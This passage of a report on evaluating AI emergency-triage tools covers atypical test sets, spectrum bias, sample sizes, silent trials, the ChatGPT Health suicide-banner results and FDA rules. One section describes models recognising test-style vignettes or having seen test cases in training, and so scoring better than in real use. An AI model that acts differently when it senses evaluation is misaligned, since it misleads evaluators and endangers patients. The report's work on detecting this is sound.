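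In the younger group, changes in each direction nearly balanced, as they would if two nurses sometimes disagreed at random. Random disagreement can't easily explain the large imbalance among older patients. Some of those older patients may have become sicker, and others may have been underrated the first time. The patients were waiting for an outpatient clinic, and some may have had new test results by the second rating, so the 44.3% doesn't apply directly to an emergency department.

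The timing of checks matters as well as their number. Kim and Jin used their Stanford data to simulate a rule that ignores the triage level. Under this rule, a nurse rechecks the patient after 80 minutes if the vital signs are stable, or after 40 minutes if any of them has changed by more than a set amount. Nurses would have made 4.4 checks per visit, compared with 4.5 in practice. The share of new low blood pressure they recorded would have risen from about 26% to 36%, and the share of new low oxygen from 13% to 30%.

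Under such a rule, a patient with a mistaken level IV rating gets checked as often as anyone else with the same readings. The rule might be harder to follow in a crowded waiting room than in a simulation. Neither this study nor the Thai one measured whether extra checks saved lives.

Wearable sensors could take readings without adding to nurses' work. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (2026) cites a study in which a wearable device detected deterioration 39 minutes earlier than standard monitoring. But the review found that research in emergency departments had covered only feasibility, accuracy and prediction, not patient outcomes. *Advantage of Vital Sign Monitoring Using a Wireless Wearable Device* tested the prediction of septic shock only in people with fever, which leaves out patients whose sepsis is hardest to recognise.

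For some patients, asking new questions is more useful than taking new measurements. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a 46-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and vomiting. Her heart rate was 75 and her oxygen saturation 98%, though her blood pressure was high at 154/113. She had previously had a torn aorta repaired. The nurse would learn little from a second set of similar readings, but could discover the danger by asking about past operations and how the pain had changed.

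### The suicide-crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

Conversation monitors look for signs of danger in what a person writes. ChatGPT Health, for example, can show a crisis-support banner when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. In the Mount Sinai team's study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios involving such thoughts. Half of the prompts, as in the rest of the study, included test results and other clinical data.

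| Scenario | Banner shown, symptoms and history only | Banner shown, with added data |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with an identified method | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent, identified method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts under acute stress, identified method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| New suicidal thoughts after job loss | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 7 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
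| Suicidal thoughts linked to alcohol | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The banner did not reliably follow the level of risk. It appeared in 17% of responses to the three scenarios with an identified method, which the team considered the most dangerous, and in 20% of responses to the other four. The team's risk categories aren't entirely consistent, since it calls the suicidal thoughts in the antidepressant scenario passive in one place and active in another. This inconsistency doesn't affect the first scenario, where the banner always appeared without the added data and never appeared with it, although the person and the suicidal thoughts were the same.

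If the trigger scores the message as a whole, adding normal blood results may have given the few words about suicide less weight and made the message look like a routine question about a laboratory report. This is an inference, because the researchers tested the product through its web interface and could see the banner but not what triggered it. The blood results may not be responsible, since the longer prompt also contained vital signs, examination findings and a mention that the results had just appeared on the patient's portal.

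Dilution also can't explain the antidepressant scenario, in which the added data made the banner more frequent. Perhaps both messages scored close to the trigger's threshold, and the extra text pushed one below it and the other above it. The 16 variants of each prompt were nearly identical, which could explain why the results were often all or nothing.

The model's advice was more consistent than the banner. For the first scenario, the physicians accepted either a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours or immediate emergency care. Based on the published totals, at least 30 of the 32 answers recommended one of these, but only 16 came with the banner. The failure seems to lie in how the product decides to show the banner rather than in how the model rates urgency. OpenAI could test a trigger that also uses the model's assessment, or one that scores each part of a message separately so that normal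 results can't offset a statement about suicide.

This was a small test of one product in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the trigger since. Every prompt was in English, had neat headings, and started a new conversation. People in crisis may hint at suicide instead of naming it, write in another language or dialect, or reveal their intentions gradually over many messages. Language models made more diagnostic errors when patients described an illness in their own style, so indirect or unfamiliar wording could plausibly cause a crisis monitor to miss people too. Testing this would require comparing different wordings of the same risk, including conversations where the danger is clear only from several messages together.

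## Building a test set of atypical cases

Ordinary test data contain few atypical patients, and an average over all patients hides what happens to them. A hospital that wants to know how many atypical patients an intake system would miss therefore has to build a test for the purpose. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the atypical forms of each dangerous illness, using clinical studies.
2. Match each atypical case with a typical case of the same illness and a harmless case that looks like the atypical one.
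3. Fix the lowest acceptable urgency for every case before running the system.
4. Run the system in the form in which patients or staff will use it, since the answer format alone can change the result.
5. Report the missed-case rate for each group of serious cases beside the overtriage rate for the harmless ones.

### Choosing and matching the cases

The list in step 1 shouldn't come from the system's training data, where any illness that doctors missed is labelled harmless. Picking cases that the system has already got wrong has the opposite fault, because it guarantees a bad score and makes any comparison with a rival system unfair. Registries, chart reviews and studies of missed diagnoses are better sources. The illnesses in the earlier sections would give sets like these:

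| Illness | Typical case | Atypical case | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Chest pressure and sweating | Nausea, fatigue and an aching jaw | Stomach upset with nausea and fatigue |
| Sepsis | Fever and a cough | A fall and new confusion, no fever | A fall in someone with dementia who is no more confused than usual |
| Stroke | Drooping face and a weak arm | Sudden dizziness and unsteadiness | Dizziness from an inner-ear problem |
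| Bleeding after a fall | Very low blood pressure | Pressure of 115 mmHg, usually 155 | Pressure of 115 mmHg, usually 118 |

The typical case shows whether the system recognises the illness at all. The look-alike, a patient with similar symptoms but no emergency, shows whether the system rates too many people as urgent. A system that rated everyone with nausea as an emergency would catch every heart attack that presents with nausea, but it would be useless for triage.

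If a patient with a harmless condition has the same intake record as a sick patient, both need the same response, such as an early ECG. Designers should mark these cases in the test set and not count the ECG for the patient with the harmless condition as a false alarm.

### A paired test with unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used matched cases to test 25 AI models that interpret images. It paired 100 medical images of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. Each model was asked the same simple question about both images in a pair, such as how many kidneys were visible, and the correct answer differed between the two. A model that gave the textbook answer regardless of the image would do well on the ordinary images and fail on all the unusual ones.

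| | Typical images | Atypical images | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% | 43 |
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 |

The students also did slightly worse on the unusual images, so those images may have been harder to read. But GPT-5's gap was 28 points wider than theirs, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it. A triage test needs a similar human baseline, which nurses can provide by rating the same cases.

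Mayer and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer was the textbook one. GPT-5 gave the textbook answer for 49.1% of the unusual images, and these made up nearly nine in ten of its errors. The equivalent in a triage test is the share of atypical cases that get the urgency suited to their harmless look-alike.

In a small follow-up, the researchers asked three models what a doctor should do next. This time the models did much better on the unusual anatomy than on the ordinary anatomy, because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct only for the unusual images. Overall, they scored about as well as a rule that ignored the image. Without the ordinary images, this tendency would have looked like skill, and a test made up only of emergencies has the same flaw.

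The benchmark involves counting and locating body parts, so it provides little evidence about triage, and it tested models from 2025. Its design is more applicable to triage than its percentages are.

### Fixing the correct answer before the test

The final diagnosis determines which group a case belongs to, but the patient's outcome is a poor guide to how urgent the case was. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, considered deaths and intensive care admissions as a reference standard but decided against them. A patient with dangerous symptoms may avoid intensive care because staff acted quickly.

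A better question is how soon the illness needs treatment. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one researcher gathered 75 guideline citations from 56 professional societies, and three physicians then rated each scenario independently. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, but all three were members of the research team, and outside raters would have been more convincing.

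A second panel that doesn't know the diagnosis can rate each case using only the information the system will receive. If these clinicians also give an atypical case a low rating, the intake record probably lacks the necessary information, and the remedy is to add a question or measurement. If they rate the case urgent and the system doesn't, the system is at fault.

Any automated reference standard also needs to be checked by hand. When Sax and colleagues reviewed records from their 2025 study, they found the program's overtriage labels so unreliable that they dropped those visits from the analysis. A hospital that relied on such labels would have a sound figure for misses, but its figure for false alarms would be meaningless.

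Evaluators also have to define "atypical" before testing. Wallace and colleagues counted burning chest pain as atypical, while the heart attack registries count only the absence of chest pain. Wallace's study had 16 atypical patients, so moving two or three of them between groups after seeing the results could change the conclusion.

### Why clear cases overstate sensitivity

Almost any system looks accurate when it is tested only on textbook cases. This is an example of spectrum bias, the error that arises when the test patients differ from those the system will be used on in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. People near the borderline between ill and healthy are the easiest to misclassify, so a study that leaves them out finds fewer errors.

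In their hypothetical example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and find that its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% of people are infected, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. A doctor who trusted the clinic figures would think that a patient with a positive result had a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance is 50%.

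*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff et al., 2021) shows how excluding borderline cases inflates a test's measured sensitivity. The researchers compared commercial and in-house antibody tests in 856 people from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, Germany. When they removed the 241 people whose blood had given borderline results in the reference test, the sensitivity of the four main tests rose by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. The inflated figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs for removal beforehand and ran the analysis only once, so they didn't search for a dramatic result.

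Suppose a triage system catches 88% of typical heart attacks and 53% of atypical ones, as the symptom checkers did on average. A test with only typical cases would give a sensitivity of 88%. If a quarter of real heart attacks are atypical, its true sensitivity is 79%, and readers can't tell from either number that the system misses almost half of the atypical patients.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

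Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system misses fewer than 5% of atypical heart attacks. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of the system catching all of *n* independent cases would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, since 0.95<sup>58</sup> is 0.051 and 0.95<sup>59</sup> is 0.048. If the system catches all 59 cases, the hospital can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

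A good system could easily fail this test by bad luck. The table shows larger tests that give the same assurance while allowing some misses. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true missed-case rate of 2% would pass each test.

| Cases | Misses allowed | Chance that a 2% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

The hospital has to choose one row in advance. If it starts with 59 cases and adds more each time the system fails, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

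Waiting for these patients to arrive would take years. In the seven departments that Yiadom and colleagues studied, about 0.09% of the patients screened at the door had a major heart attack. They estimated that 20 to 30% of such patients have atypical symptoms. At 25%, roughly one visit in 4,400 would be for an atypical major heart attack, and finding 59 would take about 260,000 visits. The California records suggest a similar or slightly larger number. In the 2025 study, 965 patients with major heart attacks had no chest pain among their first two complaints, and Sax and colleagues counted 5.3 million visits to the same hospitals in the same years. At that rate, finding 59 cases would take about 325,000 visits.

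Evaluators therefore have to look for atypical cases, which they can do by searching several years of discharge diagnoses or the records of people who went home and came back seriously ill. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) wrote vignettes from cases reported to the Swedish health inspectorate because of wrong telephone triage. Seven physicians independently played the patients and entered the symptoms into a symptom checker. Using reported errors is an efficient way to find difficult cases, but these errors were made by people, and a symptom checker that avoids them may still make different ones.

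### Reweighting to real frequencies

A test set assembled this way contains a far higher proportion of atypical emergencies than real life does. The results for each group are still valid, but any total has to be reweighted so that each group counts in proportion to its real frequency. Einhauser and colleagues did this with their antibody tests. They included nearly everyone with a positive result in an initial test but only 426 of the roughly 3,750 people without one, so they counted each person in the second group about nine times.

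Suppose a hospital tests a system on 60 cases of each kind. For the third column, we assume that 5,000 of every 100,000 visits are harmless cases that resemble an atypical heart attack.

| Group | Flagged as urgent in the test | Visits per 100,000 | Expected flags per 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical heart attack | 53 of 60 | 68 | 60 |
| Atypical heart attack | 32 of 60 | 22 | 12 |
| Harmless look-alike | 12 of 60 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

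In the test, 32 of the 44 flagged patients with vague symptoms (73%) are having a heart attack. In the department, 12 of about 1,012 flagged patients like these would be, or 1.2%. Each harmless case in the test represents 83 real visits, so flagging one more adds 83 expected false alarms. The hospital should therefore include many more harmless cases than serious ones.

Reweighting requires knowing how likely each patient was to be included in the test set. Nobody knows this for incident reports, so cases like Ilicki's can expose a weakness but can't give a rate for the whole department.

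### Comparing typical and atypical cases

Fewer cases are enough to show that a system does worse on atypical patients. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 53%, a test needs about 26 patients in each group. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If the fall is 10 percentage points, from 88% to 78%, the test needs 221 patients in each group.

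With 26 atypical cases and an observed sensitivity of 53%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 72%. That would be enough evidence of a gap to justify holding back a system, but too imprecise for a hospital to estimate how many patients the system would miss.

### Repeated runs are not new patients

Language models can give different answers to the same case, so evaluators often run each vignette many times or change minor details. The answers then resemble one another more than answers about different patients would. The design effect shows how much information is lost:

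design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per case, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (always identical). The total number of answers divided by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent patients.

ChatGPT Health's 52% undertriage rate combined 28 of 32 answers about asthma with 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. From these counts, ρ is about 0.67:

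1 + 31 × 0.67 ≈ 22, and 64 ÷ 22 ≈ 3

The 64 answers provide about as much information as answers from three different patients. Two scenarios are too few to estimate ρ well, but even if ρ were 0.3, the answers would be equivalent to only about six patients. If all 64 had come from different patients, the plausible range would be roughly 39 to 64%. With three patients, the range covers almost every possible rate. A peer reviewer made much the same point about the whole study, arguing that variations which hardly changed the output didn't amount to 960 tests.

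For a fixed number of runs, evaluators get a larger effective sample by adding cases than by repeating them. With the same ρ, 800 runs give an effective sample of about 58 patients if they cover 40 cases 20 times each, and about 480 if they cover 400 cases twice each. Repeated runs are still useful for finding cases in which the same patient gets a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on another.

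### What each source of cases distorts

| Source | Main advantage | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | Real patients with a later diagnosis | Clinicians' wording, sometimes written after triage, and no unrecognised illness |
| Vignettes written by clinicians | Rare presentations on demand | Every important fact is present and in order |
| Vignettes written by a language model | Large numbers at low cost | Familiar patterns, repeated ideas and possibly invented facts |
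| Simulated conversations | A test of whether the system asks the right questions | Patients who are too clear and cooperative |

Real records are the best starting point if evaluators remove whatever staff learned after triage. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language processing in emergency care, found that triage evaluations typically use records containing such later information, which inflates accuracy. This can invalidate the test for an atypical case, because a note that mentions a raised troponin or "rule out heart attack" already points to the diagnosis that the symptoms obscure.

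Clinicians can write cases that a hospital sees only once in several years. For one British study of symptom checkers, the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote more than 130 vignettes, each with a diagnosis and a triage recommendation, according to Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*. But Kopka, a researcher in Berlin, points out that most studies use a common set of such vignettes, which lack the context of an ordinary person's account. When Kopka compared them with descriptions that people had posted online to ask for professional advice, the type of vignette affected how well laypeople, symptom checkers and language models triaged cases.

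Vignettes written by a language model are the weakest source of atypical cases. A model that associates heart attacks with chest pain may produce a hundred versions of the same textbook patient, or an "atypical" case with an obvious clue added. Clinicians should at least check each vignette against a published case or a real record.

Simulated conversations can leave out the decisive symptom. Heerschap and colleagues had a language model play patients from real records for two triage tools. One tool asked yes-or-no questions, and the simulated patient answered "no" to any symptom that the record didn't mention. It answered "no" 78% of the time, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those answers were real denials. If nobody had asked a heart attack patient about jaw pain, the simulated patient would answer "no" when the tool asked. The other tool's simulated patient could say that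 it didn't know, but it expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its answers, which were direct and typically 13 words long.

### The SAFE-Triage framework

These simulations were part of SAFE-Triage, Heerschap and colleagues' framework for testing triage tools that patients use themselves. It combines ratings by clinicians, automated measures, judgments by a language model, and simulated cases of rare or especially dangerous illness. The researchers tested two tools with it. One was GPT-5.2 with instructions for the whole task, and the other gathered symptoms with fixed questions and set the urgency with a statistical model. The table compares both with the ESI levels that nurses had assigned to 10,030 patients at a Boston hospital.

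| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Undertriage, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Undertriage, sudden neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Undertriage, patients rated level I | 67.1% | 85.1% |

The overall undertriage rates are much lower than the rates for the patients in most danger. The comparison somewhat favors the nurses, who could see the patients and their vital signs. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's errors in level I patients were off by only one level, whereas the statistical model put 45.1% of these patients in level III or lower.

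The sample also has a spectrum problem, because every patient had been admitted to hospital and only 43 of the 10,030 had been rated IV or V. The results therefore can't show whether either tool would send patients with harmless look-alike conditions to hospital.

For heart attack, stroke and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the researchers ran 12 cases 20 times each. GPT-5.2 undertriaged three of the 12 and the statistical model one, the reverse of the larger comparison. With 12 patients, this difference could easily be due to chance. They drew the cases at random, so the framework tests dangerous illnesses but not specifically their atypical forms. A hospital could adopt the framework and add the matched sets described above.

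SAFE-Triage also shows the value of writing down the correct answers before scoring. When a language model judged the statistical tool's care recommendations without reference answers, its scores correlated at only 0.31 with the clinicians' scores. With reference answers that the clinicians had corrected, the correlation rose to 0.73. Some of that agreement arises because the same clinicians gave the scores and wrote the corrections. Even so, a hospital that uses a model to score thousands of free-text answers should give it reference answers and have clinicians check a sample of its scores.

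### When a model recognises the test

A model may have seen the test cases during training. Mayer and colleagues used public images and acknowledge that some models may have trained on them, in which case the true gap could be larger than they measured. Triage evaluators can keep their cases private, draw them from visits after the model's training ended, and replace them regularly.

A model may also detect from a new case's style that it is a test. A neat vignette that mentions nausea, diabetes and an aching jaw reads like an exam question, and the answer to an exam question about nausea is often a heart attack. The model might rate that case as urgent but miss a real patient who types "feel sick and worn out, jaw's a bit sore".

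Hints in the instructions can have a similar effect. When Mayer and colleagues told eight models that an image might show rare anatomy, seven improved on the unusual images by 4 to 14 percentage points. A triage test whose prompt mentions atypical illness would therefore overstate how well the system does without the hint.

Evaluators can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell the test cases from real intake notes. If the classifier succeeds, a language model probably can too, and the cases need rewriting in patients' own words. Evaluators can also compare how often the system flags the harmless look-alikes in the test with how often it flags similar patients in a silent trial. If the rates are 30% and 10%, for example, the test itself is probably making the system more cautious, and the system is likely to miss a larger share of cases in real use than the test suggests.

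## Replaying past records, silent trials and criteria for release

A test set shows how a system handles cases that evaluators chose. Before the system influences anyone's care, a hospital can also check it on ordinary patients in two stages. In a replay, the system rates past visits using only what staff knew at intake. In a silent trial, it rates new patients as they arrive, but nobody giving care sees the ratings.

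### Rebuilding the record as it stood at intake

Staff update a patient's record during a visit. Suppose an 82-year-old woman arrives at 10:02 and the nurse enters "fall" as the complaint. At 10:50 a doctor suspects a serious infection and changes the entry to "confusion, possible sepsis". If the database keeps only the latest version, a replay gives the system the doctor's conclusion, so a high urgency rating doesn't show how the system would have rated her at 10:02.

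Times in the record can also be misleading. A cardiologist's interpretation added at 11:30 may appear under 10:10, the time the ECG was taken. Evaluators should therefore select information by the time staff saved it, which the audit log (the list of every change to the record) usually shows. They can also ask a nurse to read 50 of the rebuilt records and mark anything nobody could have known at intake.

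Leaked information hides misses most in atypical patients, because their intake records contain the fewest clues. Suppose a system catches 88% of typical heart attacks and 53% of atypical ones when nothing is leaked. If 40% of the records in each group reveal the diagnosis and the system catches all of those, the replay will show 93% and 72%. The leak alone shrinks the measured gap from 35 percentage points to 21.

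### Patients whom nobody tested

Replaying past records also requires knowing who was really ill, but hospitals don't test everyone. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the others. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test.

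In a replay, the new system had no influence on who got tested. But staff used much of the same information, so they probably sent home, without testing, many of the patients the system would clear. The missing test results also cause the selective labels problem in training. The example below has 10,000 patients with vague complaints.

| | Flagged as urgent | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
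| Tested for a heart attack | 800 | 900 |
| Heart attacks found | 80 | 9 |
| Estimated heart attacks among all patients | 100 | 90 |

The hospital knows of 89 heart attacks, and the system flagged 80 of them, a missed-case rate of 10%. The last row uses a correction by Begg and Greenes, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes. It assumes that untested patients are ill as often as tested patients with the same rating:

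estimated cases = all patients with the rating × (cases found ÷ patients tested)

For the cleared patients, this gives 90 heart attacks (9,000 × 9 ÷ 900). The system would then have missed 90 of 190 heart attacks, or 47%. The correction also raises specificity from 55% among tested patients to 91%.

The assumption is doubtful in triage because staff test people who look ill, so those they don't test may be healthier. If only 0.2% of the 8,100 untested patients in the cleared group had a heart attack, the system missed about 25 heart attacks in total, and its missed-case rate is 20%. The error can be far larger. In the earlier example of people with a normal ECG, doctors found blockages in 90 of the 189 they tested, so the correction would estimate about 4,760 blockages among all 10,000 people, when there were actually 100.

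The estimate also depends on very few patients. If 5 tested patients in the cleared group had had heart attacks instead of 9, the corrected missed-case rate would be 33%, and with 14 it would be 58%. Simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* showed that the correction is inadequate when there are few false negatives.

A better solution is to collect the missing outcomes. A hospital could offer an ECG and a troponin test to a random sample of patients whom the system clears, which would make the assumption true for that sample. It could also follow everyone up through death registers and other hospitals' records. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lung in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, and researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. But follow-up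 would miss a small heart attack that the patient survived without treatment, so the system's sensitivity could still look too high.

### Starting from the diagnosis and searching backwards

Some of the missing patients come back, and Liberman and Newman-Toker developed a method called SPADE (symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error) to find them. In a look-back study, researchers start from a serious diagnosis and search the preceding weeks for visits that ended with a harmless diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues did this for stroke, and also compared the symptoms at those earlier visits with the symptoms expected by chance.

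Suppose a hospital finds 500 stroke patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the 30 days before their diagnosis. Of these, 60 had come in with dizziness and 20 with an injured ankle. If dizziness normally accounts for 3% of such visits and ankle injuries for 4%, the hospital would expect 15 visits for dizziness and 20 for ankle injuries. The ankle injuries are probably a coincidence, but the 45 extra visits for dizziness suggest missed strokes.

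The comparison doesn't show which 45 of the 60 visits were misses. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* criticizes SPADE for this, because it measures errors on average and is hard to interpret for one patient. So clinicians have to read the records to find the misses. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* warns that these reviewers depend on incomplete notes and may judge the first visit with hindsight.

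Those 60 visits are a good source of atypical test cases. For each confirmed miss, evaluators can rebuild the first visit's intake record and ask a panel how urgent the patient should have been rated. They shouldn't assume the nurse made the mistake, because a doctor may have sent home a patient the nurse had rated level II.

Some patients go to a different hospital for their second visit. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* accounted for this by using insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, from a database of more than 75 million people with one private US insurer. Claims link a patient's visits to different hospitals but don't include the triage note. A hospital can use claims to identify which complaints to look for, then find the cases in its own records.

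Automation could reduce the work of searching. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes that a language model first extract diagnoses from the notes, and that SPADE then remove cases in which the earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later illness. But if the filter's list of plausible links doesn't connect numb arms with heart attacks, the filter will discard the atypical patients evaluators need to find. Comparing observed and expected numbers for every complaint, including those not on the list, would help find such gaps.

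### Running the system unseen

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a silent trial as one in which the hospital logs the software's output and compares it with what happened to the patients. The trial tests the live data as well as the model. For example, 95% of patients in a replay might have a blood pressure on record because nurses entered it within the hour. If the live system rates patients as soon as the nurse types the complaint, it might have that reading for only 60%.

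Recent silent trials vary in size and purpose:

- Dutta and colleagues tested the updated Epic sepsis model silently on almost 200,000 visits and stays.
- *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital in London, from January to June 2024. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers checked its performance month by month.
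- *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents for its introduction.

None of the three tested urgency ratings at intake, so they offer little direct evidence of what a silent trial of triage would reveal that a replay would not. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance exists for them in health care.

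A silent trial of ordinary length is also too small to measure misses in a rare group. Atypical major heart attacks account for about one in 4,400 visits, so a department with 100,000 visits a year would see about 11 in six months. Even if the system caught all 11, its true missed-case rate could be as high as 24%. The trial can measure false alarms much more precisely, since harmless look-alikes arrive every day. For the rare emergencies, evaluators still need a purpose-built test set. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends both checking subgroups during the silent stage and stress-testing the system on anatomy unlike the training images before anyone uses the output.

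The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the hidden system flags someone whom staff are about to send home. A clinician outside the treating team could review these cases the same day. Sending home a patient with a probable heart attack to avoid affecting the trial data would be indefensible. The hospital should record each intervention, since it may change the patient's outcome.

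### Why good results at one hospital may not carry over

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that a model's performance can decline as patients, disease rates, coding systems, devices and working routines change. These also differ between hospitals. The updated Epic model performed better in some health systems than in others, even though each had its own adapted version.

Local routines can even change what a blank field means. Suppose 10,000 people come to hospital A with nausea, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. Nurses give an early ECG to the 4,000 who look most unwell, including 18 of the 20. Only 2 of the other 6,000 are having a heart attack, so a model trained there estimates the risk for nausea without an ECG at 1 in 3,000. At hospital B, nurses give early ECGs only for chest pain, and the risk among patients with nausea and no ECG is 1 in 500, six times the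 model's estimate.

A replay at hospital A would not reveal this error, so each hospital needs its own replay and silent trial, though hospitals can share a set of atypical cases.

### A ceiling for each group

The hospital should set a maximum missed-case rate for each named group before it sees the results. After these checks, it should decide whether to release the system by comparing that maximum with the highest rate that is plausible given the data. In this invented example, the maximum is 10%, and the fourth column shows the highest plausible rate, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

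| Group | Serious cases | Missed | Missed-case rate could be as high as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis without fever | 120 | 5 (4%) | 8.6% | Pass |
| Stroke with dizziness | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 11.3% | Collect more cases |
| Heart attack without chest pain | 60 | 12 (20%) | Well above 10% | Fail |
| Decompression illness after diving | 4 | 0 | 53% | Too few to judge |

The hospital needs a rule for groups that are too small to test the system on. A cautious rule would have a nurse rate these patients as before and let the system raise their urgency but never lower it. Staff must be able to recognise the group at intake. They can identify patients who mention a recent dive, but to include heart attacks without chest pain, the rule would have to cover everyone with nausea and fatigue.

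A fixed ceiling on the miss rate can keep out a system that is better than current practice. If nurses miss 40% of heart attacks without chest pain and the system misses 20%, rejecting the system may lead to avoidable deaths. But a system that only has to match the nurses can repeat their worst errors indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to require an advisory tool to do no worse than nurses in any named group, and to require it to meet the ceiling before it assigns triage levels without a nurse's review. If the intake record contains too little information for any system to meet the ceiling, the hospital should test the software together with an early ECG or another measurement.

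The department should also put its limit on overtriage in writing. For example, it might accept up to 20 additional false alarms for each additional emergency found, and no more than 10 extra urgent ratings a day. The right numbers depend on its staffing and on which patients would wait longer.

Testing should continue after release. The hospital can rerun its test set after every software update. It can also use what Newman-Toker and colleagues call a look-forward approach, which would mean following everyone sent home after a low rating and counting serious diagnoses in the next 30 days. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review in which 84% of frameworks for introducing clinical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

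### What US rules cover

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion. In short, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and must let that professional check the basis for its advice.

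Most hospital triage software probably fails the fourth condition. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet it, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis, and software that detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. An earlier version of the guidance also excluded time-critical software under the third condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the FDA dropped that interpretation but kept time pressure as a factor in the fourth condition.

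The rules for consumer chatbots are less clear. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But the guidance doesn't mention chatbots, and it leaves software for patients to older policies, under which the FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its requirements. When the agency released the first January version, then-commissioner Marty Makary said that companies could offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*.

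OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer shouldn't settle whether the product is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider its design and how people actually use it. Their argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that the FDA currently leaves such chatbots unregulated.

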